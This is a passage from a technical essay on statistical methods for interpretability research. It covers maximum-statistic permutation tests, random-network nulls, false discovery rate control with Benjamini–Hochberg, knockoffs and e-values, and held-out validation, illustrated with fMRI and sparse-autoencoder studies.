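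This controls the familywise error rate. If no unit has an effect, a false positive occurs only when the highest real score passes the cutoff. That score is one more maximum, drawn in the same way as the others, so this happens 5% of the time. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains why the null distribution must be built from maximum scores. If the researcher recorded the second-highest score each time, for example, some other voxel could always have scored higher, and the null distribution would not include that higher score.

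Nineteen shuffles are enough to reach p = 0.05, however many units there are, although a few hundred or more give a steadier cutoff. Shuffling takes little compute when the score is a t-value, because the network processes the prompts once and each shuffle only repeats some arithmetic on the stored activations. A probe takes more compute because the researcher has to train it again for each shuffle.

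The maximum statistic also accounts for correlations between units, which Bonferroni ignores. Each shuffle reassigns labels to whole prompts, so correlated units stay correlated. If the 348,160 neurons were 1,000 groups of identical copies, Bonferroni would still correct for 348,160 tests, while the maximum statistic would in effect correct for only 1,000. With 240 prompts of each kind, switching from Bonferroni to the maximum statistic would then raise the chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation from 55% to over 90%. Real neurons are nowhere near identical, so the gain will be smaller.

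All units need to be scored on the same scale. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise against using raw differences, because the noisiest voxels would produce nearly all the maxima and set a cutoff too high for any quiet voxel to reach. T-values mostly prevent this, but they work less well for SAE latents, which can be zero on almost every prompt. If a latent is active on only three prompts, all three will fall in the same condition in about a quarter of shuffles, so no permutation test can give it a two-sided p-value much below 0.25.

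At least one tool for studying neurons already uses the maximum statistic. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency department records and looked for neurons that responded to particular diagnoses. They scored each neuron on saliency (how much its activation reveals about a diagnosis) and selectivity (how much of its total saliency belongs to that diagnosis). With 24 layers of 192 neurons and 660 diagnostic codes, there are about three million neuron-diagnosis pairs.

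Knauer and colleagues shuffled complete sets of codes among patients, rather than each code separately. A patient with cardiogenic shock also has the broader code for shock, and separate shuffles would have broken that link. They corrected each score for multiple comparisons with the maximum statistic, then applied a Bonferroni correction because there were two scores. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significant after these corrections.

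*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, tested an older version of TabPFN with 2,304 neurons. It calculated significance with a formula that assumed scores were independent across neurons and across diagnoses. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the layers of a network and the hierarchy of diagnostic codes both violate this assumption. The most salient and selective pair was significant for two of four prediction tasks (p = 0.000002 and 0.006) but not for the other two (p = 0.89 and 1.00).

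Their saliency test was also flawed because it compared each neuron with the other neurons. The top neuron of 2,304 always gets a p-value of 1/2,304, even in a network that has learned nothing, and correcting for all the pairs raises that to 1. So saliency could never be significant, and Knauer and Rodner note that selectivity effectively decided the outcome. In three of the four tasks, the top pair involved the code for transport accidents. That code does not appear among the best pairs in *ConceptTracer*, which dropped codes that occurred fewer than 100 times. The model and the scores had also changed, so rare codes are only one possible explanation.

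### Three million analyses of people doing nothing

The largest check of a null distribution in brain imaging is *Cluster failure* by Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016). They took scans of healthy people resting without a task, invented a task schedule, and analysed the scans as though the people had followed it. One schedule alternated ten seconds of "activity" with ten seconds of "rest". They drew random groups of people and either looked for activity in one group or compared two groups. There was no real effect to find, so a valid method should have reported one in 5% of the analyses.

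They ran three million analyses with the three most common software packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) and with a permutation test. The rates below come from an earlier version, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), which covers about two million of these analyses in groups of 20 or 40 people.

| Method | Analyses with a false finding (target: 5%) |
|---|---|
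| Standard formulas, single voxels | 5% or less |
| Standard formulas, clusters of voxels with p < 0.01 | up to 60% |
| Standard formulas, clusters of voxels with p < 0.001 | much closer to 5%, but usually above it |
| No correction, p < 0.001 and at least 10 voxels | 50–90% |
| Permutation test, two groups compared | about 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | about 5%, but higher for some datasets and schedules |

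FSL's FLAME1 option was an exception. Its error rates for corrected clusters were often below 5%, and the 50–90% range for the uncorrected rule does not include it. But its low error rates seem to have come from the resting data. FLAME1 allows for people differing in how strongly they respond, and in these scans nobody responded. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports that FLAME1 made as many errors as FSL's ordinary method when the groups being compared had done a real task and had the same true response.

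The formulas failed for clusters because they make two false assumptions. The first is that the correlation between two voxels fades with distance along a bell curve, which drops almost to zero. In real scans the correlation has a much longer tail, so distant voxels rise and fall together more than expected, and chance produces larger clusters than the formulas allow for. A strict first cutoff leaves only small clusters, for which the long tail matters less. The second assumption is that the signal is equally smooth all over the brain, when in fact its smoothness varies from place to place.

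Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the results supported the formulas when researchers used them properly. Friston had helped develop the cluster formula in the 1990s. They pointed out that the formula is an approximation, well known to hold only for high cutoffs, and that p < 0.001 is usually strict enough. They repeated one of the two-group comparisons at that cutoff, using voxels close to their original size, and found acceptable error rates.

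They also defended formulas in general, arguing that when a formula's assumptions hold, no permutation test is more sensitive and most are slightly less so. A formula also gives the same p-value every time, whereas a new set of shuffles gives a slightly different one, and it does not require exchangeable data.

Flandin and Friston were right that the worst errors came from the lax cutoff, but it was the default in FSL and many researchers had used it. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post by Nichols on the NISOx blog, reports that 24% of a sample of 480 papers that tested clusters had used a cutoff of 0.01 or laxer. The original article had seemed to cast doubt on all 40,000 fMRI studies, a number Nichols regretted. In the post, he estimated that about 3,500 studies had used the lax cutoff and another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests. The 2018 paper revised the 3,500 to about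 2,500 out of 23,000.

Flandin and Friston also objected that everyone in a simulated study had the same invented schedule. If the scanner or the resting brain did something at the same moments in each person, the "false" findings could be real. Eklund and colleagues tested this by giving each person a different random schedule, with two invented tasks instead of one. The error rates did not fall and were, if anything, slightly higher.

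They then investigated why the permutation test had failed for single groups. With one group there are no group labels to shuffle, so the test randomly flips the sign of each person's result. This assumes that without a real effect, positive and negative results are equally likely. Many of the false findings were near a large vein at the top of the head, where the signal tended to line up with the invented schedule across people. The problem was worst in the dataset with the largest voxels. Changing the statistics alone did not fix it in every dataset, but removing the artefacts from the scans and using a two-sided test did. For the worst dataset, the researchers first had to retrain the cleaning software on examples they had labelled by hand.

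Most LLM units have no position in space, so the cluster formula has no direct use in interpretability, but Eklund and colleagues' method of testing it is useful there. Researchers can randomly split a set of sentences in half a few thousand times, run a selection method on each pair of halves, and count how often it selects any units.

### When shuffling makes the test too easy

A permutation test can also be badly wrong for a neural network. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) learn to solve a differential equation. They take a position and a time as input and output the solution there, such as the temperature. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, A and Honnavar, 2026) trained 36 PINNs on 12 equations and used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that follow a physical quantity, such as how steep the solution is. It scored each latent by the correlation between its activation and the quantity across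 4,000 points.

One could test this correlation with a permutation test, which shuffles the quantity's values among the points. But both the activation and the quantity change smoothly, so neighbouring points have similar values, and shuffling destroys this smoothness in the quantity. With 4,000 points, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4000} = 0.016$, so an observed correlation of 0.08 would be five standard deviations from zero. Two unrelated smooth maps can easily have a larger correlation than that. If each consisted of about 25 independent patches, correlations of 0.2 in either direction would be common. In the study, every quantity passed the permutation test with a z-score above 5, but these scores could reflect only the smoothness of both maps, which was already known.

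Like successive fMRI scans, the points were not exchangeable. An LLM study can have the same problem if it compares activations with something that changes slowly through a text, such as its topic, and shuffles individual tokens.

Patil and colleagues used other networks as the null instead. For each equation, they ran the same analysis on five untrained networks with the same architecture and at least 15 PINNs trained on different equations. A result counted if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from these networks. In the PINN trained on the Burgers equation, which describes how a shock wave forms, a linear probe recovered one term of the equation with an R² of 0.66 (1 is perfect). R² was below 0.08 for 95% of the null networks. The researchers then made five predictions of similar results for three new equations before training any networks on them, and all five held.

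Twenty is a small number of null networks for estimating a 95th percentile. By the usual calculation, the percentile falls just above the second-highest value, so a PINN could pass even if one null network scored higher, which would give p = 2/21, or 0.095. The 15 PINNs trained on other equations also covered only five equations, with three networks for each. These limitations matter little when the gap is as wide as 0.66 against 0.08, but they could matter for results closer to the cutoff.

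### Random networks as a null

*PHYSSAE* followed a suggestion from several interpretability researchers to check whether a method finds the same things in a network that has learned nothing. It often does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists studies in which random networks produced convincing heat maps of important pixels, interpretable SAE latents, and circuits that seemed to explain a behaviour. It proposes a test that uses the permutation test's formula but computes each $T_b$ from a copy of the network with new random weights instead of from shuffled labels.

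The paper tries this test on three kinds of probe. The first predicts whether a film review is positive from the average activations in each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers seemed to be starting to do better. The second predicts the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

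The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone did far better than guessing. Passing them through the random layers made the locations harder to predict, with an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end, where the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. So the trained layers add some information about geography, but a large part of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

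Comparing these probes with guessing would have made all three results look much more impressive. But a random network is not fully comparable to a dead salmon. The salmon could not see the photographs, so any link between them and its "brain activity" was false, whereas a random network receives the whole review. It turns each word into a random but consistent list of numbers, and a probe can learn that the numbers for "terrible" usually come with a bad review. This relationship is real and would hold up on new reviews and pass a test with shuffled labels, so the random networks show only that it did not come from training.

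Whether this counts against a finding therefore depends on the claim. It is a serious problem for the claim that BERT has learned to represent sentiment, but no problem for the claim that someone could read sentiment from BERT's activations.

The number of random networks also limits how small p can be. The first version of the paper used 20, so the smallest possible p was 1/21 = 0.048. A layer was significant only if it beat all 20, because losing to just one raised p to 0.095. If no layer passes such a test, that is weak evidence that the layers are no better than random. The newest version uses 100 networks, which lowers the smallest p to 0.0099. But BERT has 12 layers, and the Bonferroni cutoff for 12 tests is 0.0042, so even a layer that beat all 100 would not pass. Passing would require at least 239 random networks.

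Using the maximum statistic would take less computation. The researcher would put the layers on a common scale and record only the best layer's score for each random network, and then 100 networks would be plenty. For the place names, a gap of 25 standard deviations makes luck an unlikely explanation, whatever the smallest p might be. Converting that gap into an exact probability would require assuming that the scores follow a bell curve much further into the tail than 100 networks can confirm.

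The paper also states that no dead-salmon results can remain once the null includes fully random weights. This is a little too strong, since a test at the 5% level lets through up to 5% of them, and more if it is run on many layers or units without correcting for multiple comparisons. A random network is also an imperfect match for a trained one, because training changes activations in many general ways, such as how much they vary and how strongly they correlate. A trained network might therefore beat random ones because its activations are easier for a probe to use, even if it hasn't learned the concept. Patil and colleagues could check for this because their null included networks trained on other equations. An LLM equivalent might be a model trained on a different language or on scrambled text, but training one is expensive.

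Several other nulls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing only one block of layers, using partly trained versions of the same model, or applying a random rotation to a layer's activations. The rotation is especially relevant to claims about individual units, because it replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units in its layer without losing any information. An ordinary linear probe does about as well after the rotation as before, so this null can't test whether the layer contains a concept. It can test whether a neuron that responds to French is special. If the best unit after a random rotation usually responds to French just as strongly, then the neuron is no better than many arbitrary directions in the layer.

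Each null removes some explanations for a result and leaves others standing:

| Null | Question it answers | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all prompts | Is the link between activations and labels stronger than the choice of prompts would produce by luck? | Anything that goes with the label, including a single word in the prompts |
| Labels shuffled within pairs, documents or topics | Is there still a link among prompts that match in that respect? | Differences that the matching did not cover |
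| All weights random | Does the trained network show more than the architecture and the input provide by themselves? | General effects of training that have nothing to do with the concept |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain? | General effects of training on the layers |
| Activations rotated at random | Do individual units matter more than arbitrary mixtures of units? | Units that stand out for some reason other than the concept, such as unusually large activations |
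| Networks trained on something else | Does the result depend on what this network was trained to do? | Anything specific to this training data, whether or not the network uses it |

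## Can control of the false discovery rate tell us which units to keep?

Controlling the familywise error rate (FWER) limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than many researchers need. Someone who plans to study 200 SAE latents can live with ten bad ones, as long as they know to expect about that many. The false discovery rate (FDR) suits this aim better. It is the expected share of false positives among the selected units. If a method selects $R$ units and $V$ of them have no real effect, then

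$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right], \qquad \text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1).$$

The maximum in the first formula makes the share zero when the method selects nothing. A list of 200 latents with ten false positives has a false share of 5%, but it counts as a failure under the FWER, just as a list with 200 false positives does. If no unit has an effect, every selected unit is a false positive, so the share is 1 if the method selects anything and 0 otherwise, and the two rates are equal.

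### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way to control the FDR in 1995. For $m$ units and a target of $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $kq/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within this limit, and keep the $k$ units with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a researcher tests ten units with a target of 5%:

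| Rank | p-value | Limit (0.05 × rank / 10) | Kept at p < 0.05 | Kept by Benjamini–Hochberg | Kept by Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | yes | no | no |
| 7–10 | above 0.2 | 0.035–0.050 | no | no | no |

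The researcher keeps six units without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni. If the second p-value had been 0.011, just over its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg would still have kept that unit, because the fourth p-value is within its limit and step 3 also keeps every unit with a smaller p-value.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of selected units that are false positives. If none of the ten units had an effect, a cutoff of 0.018 would let through 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 of them on average. That cutoff selects four units, so the estimated share is 0.18 / 4 = 4.5%. For a cutoff of 0.041, the estimate is 0.41 / 6 = 6.8%, which is too high for a 5% target but low enough for a 10% one. A researcher with a 10% target would keep all six, so it is important to choose the target before seeing the p-values.

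The cutoff adapts to the data because the estimate depends on how many units pass. In the earlier Gemma 3 4B example, 3,480 of 348,160 neurons have a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations and the rest have none. The table shows roughly how many neurons each method would select.

| Method | 240 prompts of each kind: real / false | 1,000 prompts of each kind: real / false |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.001 | 460 / 345 | 3,070 / 345 |
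| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 28 / 1.5 | 2,890 / 150 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4 / 0.05 | 750 / 0.05 |

With 240 prompts, few real effects are detectable, and the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for p-values is about four in a million. With 1,000 prompts, the cutoff rises to about four in 10,000. The list of units selected with 1,000 prompts contains a hundred times as many false positives as the list from 240, but they make up about the same share of the list.

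Under FDR control, a selected unit is a false discovery only if its true effect is exactly zero. With enough text, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would therefore keep most of the network's units, because their associations are real even when tiny. The researcher still needs to set a minimum effect size.

The procedure also needs a fixed set of tests, which statisticians call a family. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of AI-written analytics code, treats 252 comparisons as its main family and its other questions as separate families. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg to select SAE latents separately for each task. For sentences such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak", this gave 39 latents in Gemma-2-9B.

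Treating each task as a separate family of tests is reasonable if researchers report every task. But if they publish only the tasks where at least one unit passed, a 5% target for each task does not guarantee a 5% false discovery rate in the published lists.

### Why brain imaging researchers adopted it

Genovese and colleagues brought FDR control to brain imaging in 2002, where familywise corrections had often left few significant results. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison by Nichols and Hayasaka in which three of 11 brain imaging studies had no significant voxels after a familywise correction.

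In a simulation by Bennett and colleagues, Bonferroni detected only 16% of the signal, while Benjamini–Hochberg detected 54%, and 4.9% of the pixels it selected were false positives. The simulation favoured Benjamini–Hochberg because a quarter of the pixels contained a signal. If only one pixel in a thousand had a signal, its result would be closer to Bonferroni's.

They also value the FDR because a 5% target means the same thing however many voxels a study tests, unlike an uncorrected cutoff. They would accept a map with an uncorrected cutoff if the researchers marked which voxels also passed a proper correction.

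### When units are correlated

The original guarantee assumes the p-values are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that it also holds for a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, when a unit with no effect happens to get a high score, the other units' scores must not tend to be lower. One-sided tests on positively correlated units can meet this condition. A neural network as a whole probably doesn't, because some neurons become less active as others become more active.

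Benjamini and Yekutieli also proposed a version that works with any dependence among the p-values. It divides the target by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$. For the ten units above, this sum is 2.93, so a 5% target becomes 1.7%, and only the unit with p = 0.001 remains. Bonferroni, which also works with any dependence, keeps two. For 348,160 neurons, the sum is 13.3, which reduces the target to 0.37%.

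Most researchers use the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure anyway. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) report that it usually keeps the FDR below the target in practice, even with correlated tests. They are more concerned that the share of false selections can vary widely from one dataset to the next. In an extreme case, if all the neurons were identical copies with no effect, the procedure with a 5% target would select nothing in 95% of experiments and the entire network in the other 5%. The false share would average 5%, but in each experiment it would be either 0% or 100%.

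Correlated units can also make a list look more reliable than it is. Suppose a list of 100 SAE latents contains 95 near-copies that all respond to positive reviews and five latents that have no effect. The false share is 5%, as intended. But if a reader counts the near-copies as one finding, the list contains six findings, and five of them are false. Candès and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where researchers control the FDR for single genetic variants but interpret the results as regions of the genome.

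### Two different null hypotheses

So far, "no effect" has meant that a unit's activation, considered separately from the other units, is unrelated to the label. This is the marginal null hypothesis. The conditional null hypothesis is that the unit adds no information about the label beyond what the other units provide. One of these hypotheses can easily be true of a unit when the other is false.

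Suppose neuron A has a correlation of 0.3 with how positive a review is. Neuron B is a copy of A with a little random noise added, so the two have a correlation of 0.99. B then has a correlation of 0.297 with how positive the review is, but only because it copies A.

| Question | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it related to the rating? (480 reviews) | z = 6.6 | z = 6.5 |
| Does it add anything to the other neuron? (480 reviews) | z = 1.0 | z = 0 |
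| Does it add anything to the other neuron? (20,000 reviews) | z = 6.3 | z = 0 |

The z-scores are expected values. A marginal test keeps both neurons. A conditional test should keep only A, but with 480 reviews it will usually keep neither, because A and B are too similar to separate. If B were an exact copy of A, no amount of data would help. Neither neuron would add information about the rating once the other was known, so both would satisfy the conditional null, even though the pair carries information about the rating.

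A conditional test can also find variables that marginal tests miss. Candès and colleagues give the example of two independent on-off variables and an outcome that occurs when exactly one of them is on. Neither variable alone is related to the outcome, but together they predict it perfectly.

A marginal test can support the claim that a unit carries information about sentiment, and a conditional test can support the claim that it carries information the other units lack. Neither test shows which units the network uses. Guo and colleagues describe a network in which two activations are identical but only the second affects the output.

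Valid p-values for conditional tests are hard to get. Candès and colleagues ran simulations with 500 observations and 200 variables, using logistic regression, the usual model for a linear probe. A variable with no effect should get p < 0.001 in 0.1% of simulations, but it did so in 1.5% to 2.3% of them. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to such p-values would not control the false discovery rate.

### How knockoffs work

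Knockoffs control the FDR for conditional null hypotheses without using p-values. The idea is to give every unit a fake twin and count how often the fakes win. The method first appeared in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), for ordinary linear models with more observations than variables. Candès and colleagues extended it to any relationship between the variables and the label and to any number of variables. For SAE latents, it works like this:

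1. Make a knockoff of each latent without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must have the same correlations as the real latents, and swapping any latent with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Train a sparse probe to predict the label from the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the probe's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the knockoff.
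4. Find the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

   and keep the latents with $W_j \ge t$.

If a latent adds no predictive information beyond the other latents, the probe should favor it no more often than its knockoff. Candès and colleagues prove that $W_j$ is then equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. The number of latents with $W_j$ below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of these null latents have $W_j$ above $t$. If 40 latents have $W_j$ above 0.2 and three have $W_j$ below −0.2, the estimated share of null latents among the 40 is (1 + 3) / 40 = 10%.

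Because of the extra 1, the method must select at least $1/q$ latents or none, so the minimum nonzero selection is 20 for a 5% target. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) points out that knockoffs therefore have almost no power when there are fewer detectable effects than this minimum, however strong the effects are.

### Knockoffs applied to a sparse autoencoder

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. From the 32,768 latents in one layer's dictionary, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation. This step did not use the labels, so it was not double dipping. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents, all with $W$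 of at least 0.158.

The evidence that many of these latents are related to sentiment seems good. There were 129 latents with $W$ of 0.158 or above, and for the cutoff to meet the 10% target, at most 11 can have had $W$ of −0.158 or below. If all 512 were null and the knockoffs were valid, the two numbers should be similar. But Enkhbayar draws several conclusions that go beyond this evidence.

A false discovery rate target of 10% limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the experiment. The share in any one set of discoveries could be 3% or 20%, so researchers can't report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The knockoffs also contain random numbers, so a new set of knockoffs would give a somewhat different list even with the same sentences. Enkhbayar used one random seed, so we don't know how much the list would change.

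Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. But a latent that is related to sentiment can fail the test because the evidence is too weak, and judging by the reported statistics, some probably did. Of the 512 values of $W$, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Null latents should be positive and negative equally often, so there should be no more than about 360 of them. That leaves at least 150 or so latents with some relation to sentiment. The 129 selected latents probably include about a dozen false positives, so the method may have missed 30 or more that are related to sentiment.

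It may have missed others because of how Enkhbayar made the knockoffs. Candès and colleagues warn that this simple construction has very low power when there are many correlated variables, because the knockoffs are almost identical to the originals.

Because the test is conditional, even a latent that follows sentiment closely is a true null if it adds no information about sentiment beyond the other 511 latents. Conversely, a latent may have been selected only because a more informative near-copy was among the 32,256 latents left out of the analysis.

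The five latents with the most negative values, from −0.297 to −0.445, had smaller weights than their knockoffs. Enkhbayar describes them as "actively misleading", but null latents have values on both sides of zero, so some will be clearly negative by chance. The method uses these latents to estimate how many null latents were equally far above zero. With new knockoffs, many of the negative values would probably become positive.

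Enkhbayar reports that the average $W$ of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average magnitude of $W$ among the rest, and that Cohen's d between the two groups is 1.79. Any cutoff on $W$ creates a gap like this. Picking the top quarter of 512 values of pure, normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7. The ratio of 5.4 does reflect the long positive tail of the real data, but the value of d is no evidence that the selected latents stand out.

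The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences used to train it. The main text attributes the figure to a classifier with all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs, while a figure caption attributes it to one with only the 129 selected latents. This matters a great deal. An ordinary linear classifier given 1,024 columns of noise would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right in training. With 129 columns, it would get about 57%. (The penalty in a sparse probe would lower both figures.)

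### Are Gaussian knockoffs suitable for sparse latents?

The FDR guarantee for knockoffs depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar assumed it was Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, although the paper's introduction states that the method does not assume normality. SAE latents are far from Gaussian. The third-ranked latent, for example, was zero on 95% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so it would be easy to tell from the original. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution, which violates the requirement in step 1, and the signs of null latents might then no longer be like coin flips.

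In simulations, knockoffs based on the wrong distribution sometimes control the FDR and sometimes don't. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested knockoffs that matched only the averages and correlations of 100 variables, as Gaussian knockoffs do. These controlled the FDR for Gaussian variables, for a mixture of Gaussians, and for genetic data with only the values 0, 1 and 2, but not for variables with frequent extreme values or for sparse variables. SAE latents can be sparse and also have frequent extreme values. But in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019), a related type of Gaussian knockoff controlled the FDR even for variables that were almost always −2, 0 or 2.

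*When Knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports many more false positives when knockoffs could not be swapped with the original variables. The researchers developed a test that detects this problem and a way to make better knockoffs by predicting each variable from all the others. The better knockoffs restored control of the FDR in simulations, including some based on brain imaging data.

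Researchers can test directly whether Gaussian knockoffs work for a particular SAE. They keep the real activations but invent a label that depends on, say, 30 chosen latents. They then run the method, count how many selected latents are not among the 30, and repeat this many times with new labels. *Deep Knockoffs* recommends a check of this kind. Enkhbayar does not report one, so we don't know whether the actual FDR was near 10%.

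### When the list of hypotheses keeps growing

Benjamini–Hochberg and knockoffs both start from a fixed list of hypotheses, but researchers often think of new ones as they see results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DISCO, a method for this situation. The team at Google DeepMind uses it to test how models behave, not what their units do. For example, an AI agent looks for dishes for which a language model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The agent suggests a dish, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

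DISCO uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null. It is like the money a gambler has after betting one dollar against the null at fair odds. Researchers who collect new data can multiply the old e-value by the new one and still have a valid e-value, so they can stop or continue whenever they like.

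The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called e-BH, keeps the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha}.$$

$E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ the number of hypotheses, and $\alpha$ the target. With ten hypotheses and a 10% target, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 100, while five discoveries require e-values of at least 20 each. The procedure controls the FDR however the hypotheses depend on one another, but it can greatly reduce power. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. With this formula, e-BH at 5% would keep none of the ten units in the first example, where Benjamini–Hochberg kept four.

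Ordinary e-BH also needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, set in advance. If a researcher allows for 100 and tests only 20, every e-value has to be five times as large as it would with a limit of 20. DISCO uses the number actually tested, but it restricts the agent. When choosing what to test next, the agent can see only which broad range each e-value falls in, not the model's outputs. It also stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches a set maximum or after a set number of rounds. These rules limit how much earlier results can influence how many hypotheses are tested, and a small adjustment to the target false discovery rate accounts for the remaining influence.

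Madras and colleagues tried DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks. They checked each discovery with 100 new queries. When AI agents relied on their own judgement without a statistical test, between 40% and 95% of their discoveries were false. Adding e-BH brought the FDR to around the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. The table compares DISCO with two other methods that also use e-values.

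| Method | Text tasks: discoveries / confirmed | Image tasks: discoveries / confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| e-BH with a preset limit on hypotheses | 4.7 / 4.4 | 4.3 / 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.4 / 7.1 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| Fixed cutoff for each hypothesis, no FDR control | 8.4 / 7.9 | 6.1 / 5.9 |

The fixed cutoff did about as well as DISCO here, but it failed to control the false discovery rate in simulations where real effects were rare, as they may well be among a network's units.

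A study that scores all 32,768 latents in one dictionary doesn't need DISCO, because its list of tests is fixed. DISCO could help when researchers keep adding layers, models or new ideas about what a latent responds to. It requires answers that don't depend on earlier queries, which a model with fixed weights provides. It also requires new prompts in every round. These are easy to produce, but many studies reuse a fixed set of stimuli, and Madras and colleagues leave the reuse of data as an open question. Researchers would also have to choose the next test without looking at the texts that activate a latent most, and many of them get their ideas from those texts.

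*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khera, used e-values to test 89 SAE latents in GPT-2 small. It computed the e-values from ablations on a task of completing sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. With a 5% target for the false discovery rate, e-BH selected six latents, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none. If their target was also 5%, they could not have selected just six, because they must select at least 20 if they select any. The two methods also tested different things, because the ablations measured whether the model needed a latent, while knockoffs test only whether it adds information about the label.

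*Certified Interventional Fidelity* develops similar tests for other interventions, such as activation patching. These tests remain valid when researchers check results as they come in and change their plans.

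## Does checking on held-out data settle the matter?

A permutation test corrects only for choices that a researcher can write into code and repeat. Held-out data also protect against informal choices, such as trying ten layers or picking a unit that looked interesting. But the held-out prompts usually come from the same source as the prompts used to make those choices, and researchers often look at them more than once, so a result can pass a held-out test and still be misleading.

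### What to fix before the test

The simplest method is sample splitting, in which the researcher divides the prompts into a selection set and a held-out set. The held-out set must not influence any of the choices, so the researcher has to fix several things before opening it:

- the units, including the layer and the token position
- the cutoff, because trying several on the held-out prompts and reporting the best one brings the bias back
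- the direction of each unit's effect
- the ablation value (zero, an average, or the unit's value on another prompt)

Researchers can easily forget to account for the direction of each unit's difference when they check it on held-out data. In the earlier example of 10,000 units with no effect, with 100 new prompts in each condition, the top 100 units would show an average difference of about zero. But if the researcher ignored the signs and averaged the sizes of the differences, the result would be about 0.11 standard deviations.

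The ablation value can matter just as much. In the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the gap between selected and random units was much smaller when ablation set units to an average value rather than to zero. Anyone who tried both on the held-out prompts could have reported the larger gap.

Related prompts also have to be in the same set. If two prompts tell the same story but end with different questions, splitting them lets details of the story leak into the test.

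### Cross-validation produces several lists

When prompts are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the prompts into ten equal parts, use nine to select units, and test those units on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested on each part once.

Each of the ten rounds of cross-validation selects units using slightly different prompts, so units near the cutoff appear in some of the ten lists but not others. The average result shows how well the selection method works, but it does not test any single list. If the researcher then selects a final list using all the prompts, none are left to test it.

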